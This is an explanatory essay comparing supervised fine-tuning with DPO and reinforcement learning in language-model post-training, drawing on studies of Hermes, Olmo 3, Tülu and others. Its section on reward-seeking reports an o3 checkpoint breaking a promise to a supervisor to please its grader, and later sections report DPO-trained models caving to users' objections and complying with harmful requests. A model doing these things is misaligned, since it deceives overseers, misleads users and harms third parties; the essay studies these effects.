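This term was meant to preserve the format of the model's answers and to stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely. Meta also discarded pairs whose responses were too similar, and used only those in which annotators considered the chosen response clearly better. That agrees with Razin and colleagues' findings on similar pairs.

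The SFT term rewards raising the probability of the chosen response itself, but its strength depends on whether developers sum or average the loss over that response's tokens. If they sum it, the total loss in the worked example starts at 4.69, falls to 4.07 when the chosen response becomes more likely, and rises to 5.27 when both responses become less likely. If they average it instead, and the response has 20 tokens, the total loss starts at 0.89 and falls in both cases, to 0.65 when the chosen response becomes more likely and to 0.71 when both become less likely. Averaging therefore still favours the first outcome, but training can also lower the loss by making both responses less likely.

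## The case for stopping at supervised fine-tuning

A developer can avoid these risks by releasing the model straight after SFT. The arguments for doing so are that preference training adds too little, costs too much, has results that are hard to predict, and gives the model somebody else's preferences. Some of these arguments apply to DPO, but others apply mainly to reinforcement learning.

### LIMA and the view that imitation is enough

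*LIMA*, a 2023 paper from Meta by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, was an early statement of the imitation-only view. It proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later training only teaches it which style of text to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good demonstrations should be enough to teach that style.

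"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a model, LIMA, made by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human raters compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

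These rival models started from different pretrained models, and Zhou and colleagues did not try preference training on LIMA. Their result shows how well a model can perform after training on a few demonstrations, but not whether preference training would have helped.

The hypothesis is probably too strong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples from the LIMA data with fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific examples worked far better on their own task, so fine-tuning can teach more than style. But both models learned by imitation, so this result is not an argument for adding DPO.

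### Hermes 3 and the small gain from DPO

The clearest case of a developer trying DPO and then leaving it out is Hermes 3, a family of models that the American company Nous Research built on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024), in *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, give these scores for the 8B model:

| Test | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4All (average of seven common-sense and reading tests) | 72.03 | 72.30 |
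| AGIEval (questions from entrance and professional exams) | 40.17 | 41.26 |
| BIG-Bench | 44.57 | 43.04 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.43 | 58.69 |
| IFEval | 66.17 | 66.70 |
| MT-Bench | 8.18 | 8.27 |

The IFEval gain is about three of the test's 541 prompts, and the MT-Bench gain is smaller than the 0.1 that NVIDIA's researchers treat as noise. Teknium and colleagues described DPO's overall effect as moderate but positive. At 70B and 405B they found the improvement "negligible" and kept the SFT models, though they published no figures for those sizes.

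This reason applies directly to DPO, which the Hermes team tried. But they used a light form of it, training a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) instead of updating the whole model, and their report does not describe the preference pairs. Other developers gained much more from the DPO stage. In Olmo 3, for example, DPO helped after further SFT had begun to do harm. The Hermes result therefore shows only that one DPO run added little to one SFT recipe.

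Critics can also point out that Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct models, which were trained with several rounds of SFT and DPO, followed precise instructions better than Hermes 3.

| IFEval | Hermes 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 62.25 | 80.15 |
| 70B | 81.21 | 87.25 |
| 405B | 84.87 | 87.09 |

The largest gap, at 8B, is not evidence about the effect of leaving out DPO. The Hermes 8B model in this comparison has the same AGIEval, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench scores as the version trained with DPO, so both 8B models had DPO training. Only the comparisons at the two larger sizes are between SFT alone and SFT with DPO, and those gaps are about six and two points. Meta's training data also differed from Nous Research's.

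More SFT could have closed most of the gap at 70B. Teknium and colleagues scored the model after each pass over the data, and its IFEval score rose from 76.52 after the first pass to 81.33 after the third and 86.61 after the fourth. They released the model from the third pass because the fourth lowered other scores, including MT-Bench, which fell from 8.99 to 8.67. The fourth pass changed the IFEval score ten times as much as DPO did at 8B, so when to stop SFT can matter more than whether to add DPO.

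### Hermes 4 and 4.3

Nous Research trained the next generation, Hermes 4, on a much larger set of examples. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes about five million examples containing 19 billion tokens, compared with 390 million tokens for Hermes 3. Most of the examples include long reasoning. The report describes only supervised training and gives no reason for leaving out DPO. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a later 36B model, made by applying the same recipe to a different pretrained model.

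Hermes 4 shows that imitation at this scale can produce a strong model. With reasoning on, the 405B version scored 81.9 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 78.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. On Arena-Hard, a chat test scored by a judge model, Hermes scored 93.7 and Qwen3 scored 93.9. With reasoning off, however, Hermes scored only 53.5 on Arena-Hard, against 91.7 for Qwen3.

Precise instruction following remained a weakness. With reasoning on, Hermes 4 405B scored 81.5 on IFEval, about ten points below Qwen3 235B, even though Hermes's training data included constraints of the kind IFEval tests. The gap was wider at 14B, where Hermes 4 scored 74.8 and Qwen3 scored 91.6. Both 14B models were built on the same pretrained Qwen3 model, so that cannot explain the gap. Hermes 4's lack of a preference stage may not explain it either, because Alibaba's data and methods also differed from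 Nous Research's.

### Null results in small experiments

Two small studies from 2026 also found that DPO added almost nothing. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a system developed at the payments company PayPal to predict how people will react to a change in a product or policy. The system reads about the change and recommends one of five actions, such as releasing or delaying it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with SFT, trained a second version with DPO on top, and tested both on 50 real episodes.

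SFT alone and SFT with DPO were right on the same 62% of episodes. When the prompt defined the five actions more clearly, SFT alone scored 78% and SFT with DPO scored 76%, a difference of one episode. Khedar and colleagues call the effect of their preference data null.

DPO had little chance to help here. The team used only 267 preference pairs, some of which taught the model to avoid invalid output, and the SFT model already gave valid output in all 50 cases. Fifty cases are also too few to detect a small gain reliably.

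Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT alone, 89.46% with DPO alone and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. Each figure comes from a single run, and Feng and Yang do not treat the differences as statistically significant.

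The mathematics of this task makes a large difference unlikely. The model gives one score to the correct label, $a_c$, and another to the wrong label, $a_r$. With only two labels, the SFT loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{a_c}}{e^{a_c}+e^{a_r}} = -\log\sigma(a_c-a_r)$$

The preference pairs had the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. The DPO loss as Feng and Yang write it, without a reference model, is

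$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_c-a_r)\big)$$

The two losses are the same apart from the factor $\beta$, and a reference model would only shift the difference by a fixed amount for each example. The rejected label also adds no information, because with two options, the correct label determines the incorrect one.

In the second task, as in ordinary chat, a rejected answer could provide information that the chosen one did not. The model continued Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. Each training pair used the real continuation as the chosen response and a model's attempt as the rejected one. The team tried three ways of building the pairs, and the best raised a measure of overlap with the original by 0.28 points, about as much as the score varied when only the random seed changed. This was again a weak test of DPO, because it used at most 325 pairs from no more than 97 poems.

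These null results support the modest advice in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, teaching material on post-training, that developers should first see how far SFT can go. The lecture notes that many specialised models succeed with SFT alone and that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough. But it also describes SFT as the foundation for preference training, so this is advice about where to start and doesn't rule out preference training later.

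### The cost of a second stage

Preference training needs pairs of answers and a way to rank them, and DPO takes more computation per training step than SFT. SFT processes one answer with one model, while DPO processes two answers with both the model in training and the reference model. A common rule of thumb is that updating a model on some text takes three times as much computation as running the model on it without an update. If running a model on one answer takes 1 unit of computation, an SFT example takes 3 units and a DPO pair with answers of the same length takes $2 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 8$.

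Memory can be a harder limit. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 405B model takes 810 gigabytes, which would more than fill ten of the 80-gigabyte processors Nous Research used. The Hermes 3 team needed at least seven machines with eight processors each to run SFT alone at that size. Even then, it had to move parameters in and out of ordinary memory, which made training about 45% less efficient.

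The LoRA adapter removed the need for a second copy of the model for reference. LoRA training leaves the original weights unchanged, so switching the adapter off restores the reference model. A developer who wants to update the whole model can instead compute and store the reference model's probabilities for every preference pair before training, because they never change.

Preference data need not be expensive either, since a preference label can cost less than a demonstration and Geng and colleagues' pairs needed no judge. Good demonstrations also take effort, and Zhou and colleagues describe writing varied prompts and careful answers by hand as "laborious".

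A better objection is that DPO has more settings to tune. It adds $\beta$ and choices about which preference pairs to use and how many. In Feng and Yang's classification task, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The settings may matter much more for larger models, since two studies with nearly the same models and data found opposite effects on school mathematics. A team that cannot afford to run DPO several times and test each result broadly has a good reason to skip it.

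The amount of computation required is a stronger argument against reinforcement learning than against DPO. For InstructGPT, reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computation as SFT. A recipe without DPO can still require a lot of computation. Supervised training of Hermes 4 405B took 71,616 processor-hours, compared with 2,086 for Hermes 3 405B on an older type of processor.

### Predictability

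Before running SFT, developers can read the example answers and remove what they dislike. They can't check in the same way what a model will learn when it is trained to raise a score, because the model may find a way to raise it that nobody intended.

The Hermes 4 report comes close to giving this as a reason for using SFT. The 14B model reasoned for so long that it reached its length limit before answering 60% of problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench. Reinforcement learning could have penalised long answers. Teknium and colleagues instead took the model's own reasoning, inserted an end-of-reasoning marker at 30,000 tokens, and ran a second round of SFT that trained the model on the decision to stop and left the reasoning itself out of the loss. They wanted the effect to be "minimal and targeted".

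Almost all the overlong answers disappeared. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 28.6 to 42.5, while the 2025 AIME score fell slightly, from 48.7 to 46.8. DPO and a reward for short answers both give a developer less exact control over which tokens to change.

Reading the data in advance is practical only for small datasets. LIMA's examples contain about 750,000 tokens, which a person could read in a working week. At the same speed, the 19 billion tokens behind Hermes 4 would take one person more than 450 years of full-time work. Nous Research therefore relied on judge models and about a thousand automatic checkers to filter the data.

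Filtering of this kind brings SFT closer to reinforcement learning than the names suggest. Suppose a checker gives an answer a reward $R$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The gradient of the model's expected reward on a prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R] = P_\theta(R=1)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\,R=1\big]$$

The expectation on the right is an SFT step on the model's own passing answers. The first factor, the share of answers that pass, only changes how much each prompt counts. So one step of SFT on fresh, filtered answers pushes the model in the same direction as one step of simple reinforcement learning. The important difference is that reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the updated model, so it can reinforce a trick as soon as the model produces it, whereas Hermes 4 was trained on a fixed collection,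 much of it written by other models.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that such training can teach a model to seek high scores from the program or model that grades its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

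A model that does what its developers want behaves like one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader favour the same behaviour. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the developers and the grader disagreed. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these goals. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

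| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when its developers had said they wanted something else. The same trend appeared more weakly in harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the documents described a conflict between developers and users, rather than between developers and the grader, the side the model favoured changed comparatively little during the run. This suggests the model was not simply becoming more responsive to anything in the documents.

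This is a strong argument for caution about reinforcement learning, but the study did not test DPO. Ordinary DPO has no such grader, so a model gains nothing by learning what a grader rewards. The model can still learn the preferences of whoever ranked the pairs, including a preference for flattery.

Developers can read DPO's data in advance, just as they can with SFT, but they cannot tell from it how the model will behave, because DPO pushes the model away from the rejected answer and past the preferred one. Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs that preferred three headings to two, and it wrote 81, which a reader of those pairs would not have expected. DPO is therefore less predictable than SFT, but it lacks the feedback loop that makes reinforcement learning hard to predict.

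SFT can also surprise its developers. Khedar and colleagues' SFT model scored 73% on 11 cases with its usual prompt but 0% with a more general one, because it no longer kept to the five permitted actions. A model trained only by imitation can also learn to try to please its grader. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT alone to train three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, reports that on short programming tasks each version favoured the party it had learned to please.

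### A neutral character

Nous Research wants a model that takes on whatever role its user or operator assigns. The Hermes 3 report calls the models "neutrally-aligned" and argues that safeguards belong in the systems people build around a model, because building them into the model can close off lines of thought. "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," it says. The team therefore removed refusals from the training data. The 405B model depends so heavily on its instructions that it does not always behave like a helpful assistant when they are blank.

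Teknium and colleagues kept this policy for Hermes 4. They wrote 166 requests of kinds that leading models usually refuse and scored each model mainly on how often it complied. For three kinds, including requests about self-harm and about exploitation and human trafficking, a refusal counted as the right answer. Hermes 4 405B scored 57.1 with reasoning on. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained from the same base model, scored 21.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 11.3. Whether a high score is good depends on where one thinks safeguards belong.

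If the judge prefers cautious answers with disclaimers, preference training will make the model more cautious, whatever its operator asks for. This concern applies to both DPO and reinforcement learning, because both train a model to match a judge's preferences.

However, preference pairs need not favour caution. A developer could build pairs in which the chosen response stays in character and the rejected one breaks off to add a disclaimer. Nous Research evidently saw no conflict between DPO and neutrality, since it dropped the DPO stage only for its larger models, and did so because the gain was small. SFT data can also reflect a judge's taste. For much of the Hermes 4 data, a judge model graded each answer on qualities such as style and tone, and the team kept only the answers that passed.

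NVIDIA's SteerLM method still uses people's judgements to shape the model, but lets users adjust which qualities its answers favour. A model first rates existing answers on qualities such as helpfulness. SFT then trains a language model to write answers that match a requested set of ratings, which users can change when they use the model. NVIDIA presents this as simpler than RLHF because it needs only the standard language-modelling loss.

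A judge's taste can shape the model trained on its feedback, as one team that used preference training has acknowledged. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13B model trained only on English text from before 1931. Its developers wanted to turn it into a conversation partner without using modern chat transcripts or instruction data. They applied online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge them. The software developer Simon Willison quotes them acknowledging that feedback from a modern AI "inevitably" makes the model's behaviour anachronistic. After training, a smaller 7B version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists of modern web articles.

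The talkie team then ran another round of SFT on selected conversations between their model and Claude Opus 4.6 to smooth out the model's remaining conversational faults. This added a second modern influence, this time through imitation.

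## Whether the loss function or the preference data causes the side effects

Developers can avoid DPO's side effects by building better preference pairs if flawed data causes them, but better pairs will not be enough if the loss function is the cause. Experiments that change one while holding the other fixed suggest that the two act together. A contrastive loss, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely, magnifies the differences between chosen and rejected responses, and the data determine what those differences are.

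### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

The fullest experiment of this kind is reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Columbia universities. They measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." A model's sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these challenges after which it switched to a wrong answer.

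Olmo 3 7B Instruct's rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR, so nearly all of the rise came at the DPO stage. Almost half of the 260,000 preference pairs at that stage were delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For nearly all the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models.

Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on each half. The rate was 21.1% with the GPT-judged pairs alone. With the delta-learning pairs alone, it was 38.1% in the paper's full results but 35% in its text. When the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the delta-learning pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

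Qwen3-32B's own rate is only 13.6%, so the model did not simply copy its teachers. To find out what it had learned, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on the same prompts, using answers from different pairs of teachers. The table shows some of the results, beginning with the original pair.

| Chosen teacher over rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate after DPO |
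|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-0.6B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

The student's sycophancy rate depended much more on the ratio between the teachers' rates than on the chosen teacher's own rate. The logarithm of that ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). In the two OLMo 2 rows, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and preferring its answers raised the student's rate. The effect therefore does not come only from preferring a more capable teacher.

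The rule has exceptions. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet training the student to prefer Qwen3-14B's answers doubled its sycophancy rate, and training it to prefer Qwen3-4B's answers halved the rate. Some other difference between the two teachers must have mattered, but the study does not identify it.

### Why a student can exceed both teachers

Blank and colleagues explain the pattern with DPO's implicit reward. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$. Given two answers $y$ and $y'$, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives the chance that $y$ is the one from C:

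$$\frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')+p_C(y')\,p_R(y)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}-\log\frac{p_C(y')}{p_R(y')}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. Putting that reward into the formula for the best model gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

SFT on C's answers trains the model to match $p_C$. But a habit that is rare in C's answers can become common in a model trained with DPO if it is much rarer in R's answers.

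If giving in and standing firm are treated as the only two possible answers, the odds of giving in are about 26 times higher for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-0.6B. With $\beta = 1$, the formula would raise a student's rate of giving in from 12.5% to about 79%, or lower it to about 0.5% if the labels were swapped. The student's actual rate was 38% with the original labels and 0.6% with the swapped ones. The formula strictly applies only to the kinds of conversation in the training data, and these pairs contained almost no arguments about facts. But it explains how a student can become far more sycophantic than either teacher.

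### Changing the loss and then the data

Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT model on Olmo 3's preference data in eight ways to test whether the loss function mattered. The last column shows how often they could not extract an answer from a model's reply to a challenge.

| Further training | Sycophantic agreement rate | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 2% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% | 0% |
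| DPO | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's rise, even though its learning rate was five times as high. All six other contrastive losses produced a rise at least as large as DPO's. The APO-Down and IPO figures are less reliable because many of the replies were unreadable, but ORPO's figure does not have this problem. ORPO adds a contrastive term to the ordinary SFT loss, so including an SFT term did not prevent the rise.

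Tülu 3 shows the effect of changing the data instead. The official 8B model's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. Its preference pairs used answers from a varied pool of models, ranked by a GPT judge. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate after DPO was 27.0%.

The two comparisons suggest that the loss and the data both contribute to the increase in sycophancy. Switching from SFT to a contrastive loss on the same data more than doubled the increase, and changing which models wrote the answers while keeping a contrastive loss turned a decrease into an increase. DPO does not make models sycophantic in general, but it can turn a small difference between two teachers into a large change in the student. Better preference pairs can prevent this, as the official Tülu 3 model shows, but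 a developer would have to compare the models that wrote the answers as well as read the answers.

The size of the effect depends on how the user objects. In six further challenges where the user named a particular wrong answer, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. DPO therefore made Olmo 3 more likely to give in to vaguer objections, but not to these stronger ones. The student models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers only multiple-choice questions about facts.

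A second analysis of Olmo 3's preference data, *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), found less sycophancy than the first. It was published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models and sells a tool based on this research. Goodfire trained mostly Llama models on the data, and their overall sycophancy barely changed. Sycophancy increased in one narrow case, where the models began to praise users who asked profound-sounding but meaningless questions about physics. Both findings can be right, because flattery and giving in to an objection are different behaviours, and the starting models also differed.

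### Searching for the responsible examples

If a few bad pairs caused a side effect, removing them should prevent it. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found a case where this largely worked. After DPO, the older OLMo 2 7B model often complied with harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, if the request included an instruction about format. For example, it would refuse to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but would write one when asked for no more than 50 words.

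To trace the change, Xiao and Aranguri used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They collected 150 requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model obeyed. They ran both answers through the SFT model, averaged the activations for each and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction representing the change in behaviour. They then computed the same difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction.

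In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways and reran DPO each time.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove answers by the four worst of the 20 source models | 84% |

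Removing pairs did not hurt mathematics or precise instruction following, while swapping labels slightly lowered GSM8K scores. The loss was the same throughout, so most of this side effect came from particular data. Each of these pairs visibly favours the unwanted behaviour, which makes the cause easy to see.

Goodfire reports something similar for Olmo 3's preference data. In some pairs, the prompt placed a harmful request inside a fictional story and the preferred answer complied. Models trained on the data became more likely to answer such requests, and correcting for those pairs restored their refusals with little loss of performance. Goodfire also predicted from the data alone which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken, and its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the models learned.

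Sycophancy was much harder to trace. Blank and colleagues applied Xiao and Aranguri's method to Olmo 3 and removed up to 60,000 pairs, but the model stayed about as sycophantic as before. They then used a second method to select the 25,000 delta-learning pairs most likely to encourage sycophancy. With the Olmo 3 training settings, those pairs had no more effect than 25,000 random ones.

An audit of the preference pairs suggests why. Only about 4% were multi-turn conversations, and the team found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The chosen response never gave in to a false correction in those 11. The team then had Anthropic's Sonnet 5 judge how far each response in the dataset agreed with the user, and about 6% of both chosen and rejected responses showed agreement. When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. A reader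 of these pairs would expect them to discourage sycophancy.

The sycophancy instead grew with the amount of data. Training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 14.3%, 50,000 gave 27.3% and 100,000 gave 33.0%. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO model. Each pair seems to add a little sycophancy, so removing even a large minority of them leaves much of the effect. This would be expected if the model were learning general differences between the two teachers.

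Research on a wider range of traits also suggests that the dataset as a whole causes the side effects. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, measured which values Olmo 3 7B favoured after each stage of training. The model came to favour safety-related values more during SFT and less during DPO. The team predicted DPO's changes using only the preference data and the model's activations, and the predicted ranking of changes had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual ranking. *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the work, reports that using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions.

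That account also gives a reason not to read too much into the most influential example. Olmo 3 learned during DPO to validate a user's delusions. The example that the tracing method ranked highest favoured complying over refusing, but the lowest-ranked example favoured refusing. Any behaviour has a most influential example, and finding it does not explain why the opposing examples failed to outweigh it. Xiao and Aranguri avoid this objection by retraining the model to check that the pairs they found mattered.

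SFT, which does not use a contrastive loss, can also produce side effects that are hard to trace to particular training documents. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove habits that an OLMo model had picked up during SFT, such as telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible did not reduce the habit. For most behaviours, no method of choosing documents worked better than removing them at random. So if filtering fails to remove a side effect of DPO, that alone is not evidence that the loss caused it.

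### Multilingual preference data

Tülu 2's losses on questions in other languages raise the same problem, since its preference pairs were mostly English. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tested the role of language by holding the loss fixed and varying the languages in the pairs. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had gone through SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. They trained it with DPO and, in separate runs, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new answers during training. The same reward model ranked DPO's pairs and scored RLOO's answers.

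The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's, and how often it preferred the starting model's answers. The remaining comparisons were ties. The figures are averages over all 23 languages.

| Training data | DPO: wins / losses | RLOO: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts in English | 43.3% / 40.6% | 46.4% / 38.9% |
| 50,000 prompts in 5 languages | 43.8% / 39.1% | 54.4% / 35.8% |
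| 50,000 prompts in 23 languages | 47.0% / 37.1% | 54.0% / 38.0% |
| 230,000 prompts in 23 languages | 50.2% / 39.0% | 53.4% / 37.0% |

Spreading the data over 23 languages, with the same loss and the same number of prompts, raised DPO's lead from 2.7 to 9.9 points. Even training on English alone did not harm chat in other languages on average. DPO on multilingual pairs left test scores almost unchanged. The score on a multilingual version of MMLU rose from 48.2 to 48.5, and the score on a multilingual set of school mathematics problems fell from 36.6 to 36.1. Dang and colleagues credit this stability partly to suitable regularisation, and they used a fairly high $\beta$ of 0.5.

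The results make it unlikely that the DPO loss necessarily damages other languages. They do not prove that English-only pairs caused Tülu 2's losses, because Dang and colleagues measured chat quality more thoroughly than the kind of question answering on which Tülu 2 declined. As the share of English prompts shrank, DPO's win rate in English fell from 52.0% to 44.5%, while RLOO's rose from 47.5% to 53.0%. However, the test had only 200 prompts per language.

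### A model's own answers and borrowed answers

Preference data also differ in where the answers come from. On-policy pairs contain answers from the model being trained, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts answers from a recent version of it. Off-policy pairs contain answers from other models or people. Developers often compromise by generating a batch of the model's own answers before training, so they don't have to run a judge while it trains.

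Borrowed pairs can fail because, as *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) points out, they may contain mistakes the student would never make, or good answers it is extremely unlikely to produce. The student then learns to avoid errors it would not have made. The squeezing effect is another risk, since it is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable.

*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) compared the two kinds of data in seven European languages. The researchers had EuroLLM-9B write 64 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response. As the rejected response, they used the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, which gave a clear difference without always using the worst answer. They then repeated the experiment with answers from the smaller aya-3B. The table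 shows the change in EuroLLM's test scores, averaged over the seven languages, after training on all seven together.

| Training method | EuroLLM's own answers | aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the highest-scoring answer | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO on the pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from DPO require a model's own answers. Their averages only weakly support this, as the two DPO results differ by 0.2 points. The difference is much larger for SFT, which did no harm on average with the model's own answers but a lot of harm with borrowed ones. This makes sense because SFT also copies the weaknesses of the borrowed answers. However, the borrowed answers came from a smaller model, so their quality changed along with their origin. The team also used a learning rate 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO, which probably accounts for some of the damage.

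*Thomson* (2026) reports that simple SFT quickly weakened a model's general abilities, even when the training mixture was broad and included general data from earlier stages. DPO on off-policy preference pairs did much less harm, so the developers used it to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

On-policy pairs can also cause side effects. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, both models were trained only on answers they had generated themselves, yet they complied with harmful requests more often afterwards, because the preferred and rejected answers in many pairs were too similar.

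### DPO and online reinforcement learning

A model's own answers also go out of date as training changes the model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by comparing three versions of DPO, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. In the online version, the current model wrote new answers at every step. In the semi-online version, the answers came from a copy of the model that was updated to match the one in training only every few steps.

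They also trained models with GRPO, which always samples new answers. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. The two columns below come from separate training runs, one on mathematics problems and one on chat prompts.

| Method | MATH-500 after mathematics training | AlpacaEval 2 after chat training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
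| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

In this experiment, training on fresh answers mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. Online DPO produced results similar to GRPO's, especially in mathematics, but very different from those of offline DPO, which uses the same loss. Updating the answers every 10 steps worked almost as well as updating them at every step.

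Training on answers sampled from a recent version of the model may also reduce likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the chosen responses did not become much less likely during their online and semi-online mathematics runs. Adding an SFT term, a common remedy for displacement, did not help. So displacement, although it follows from the form of the DPO loss, may cause little trouble when the preference data are regenerated during training.

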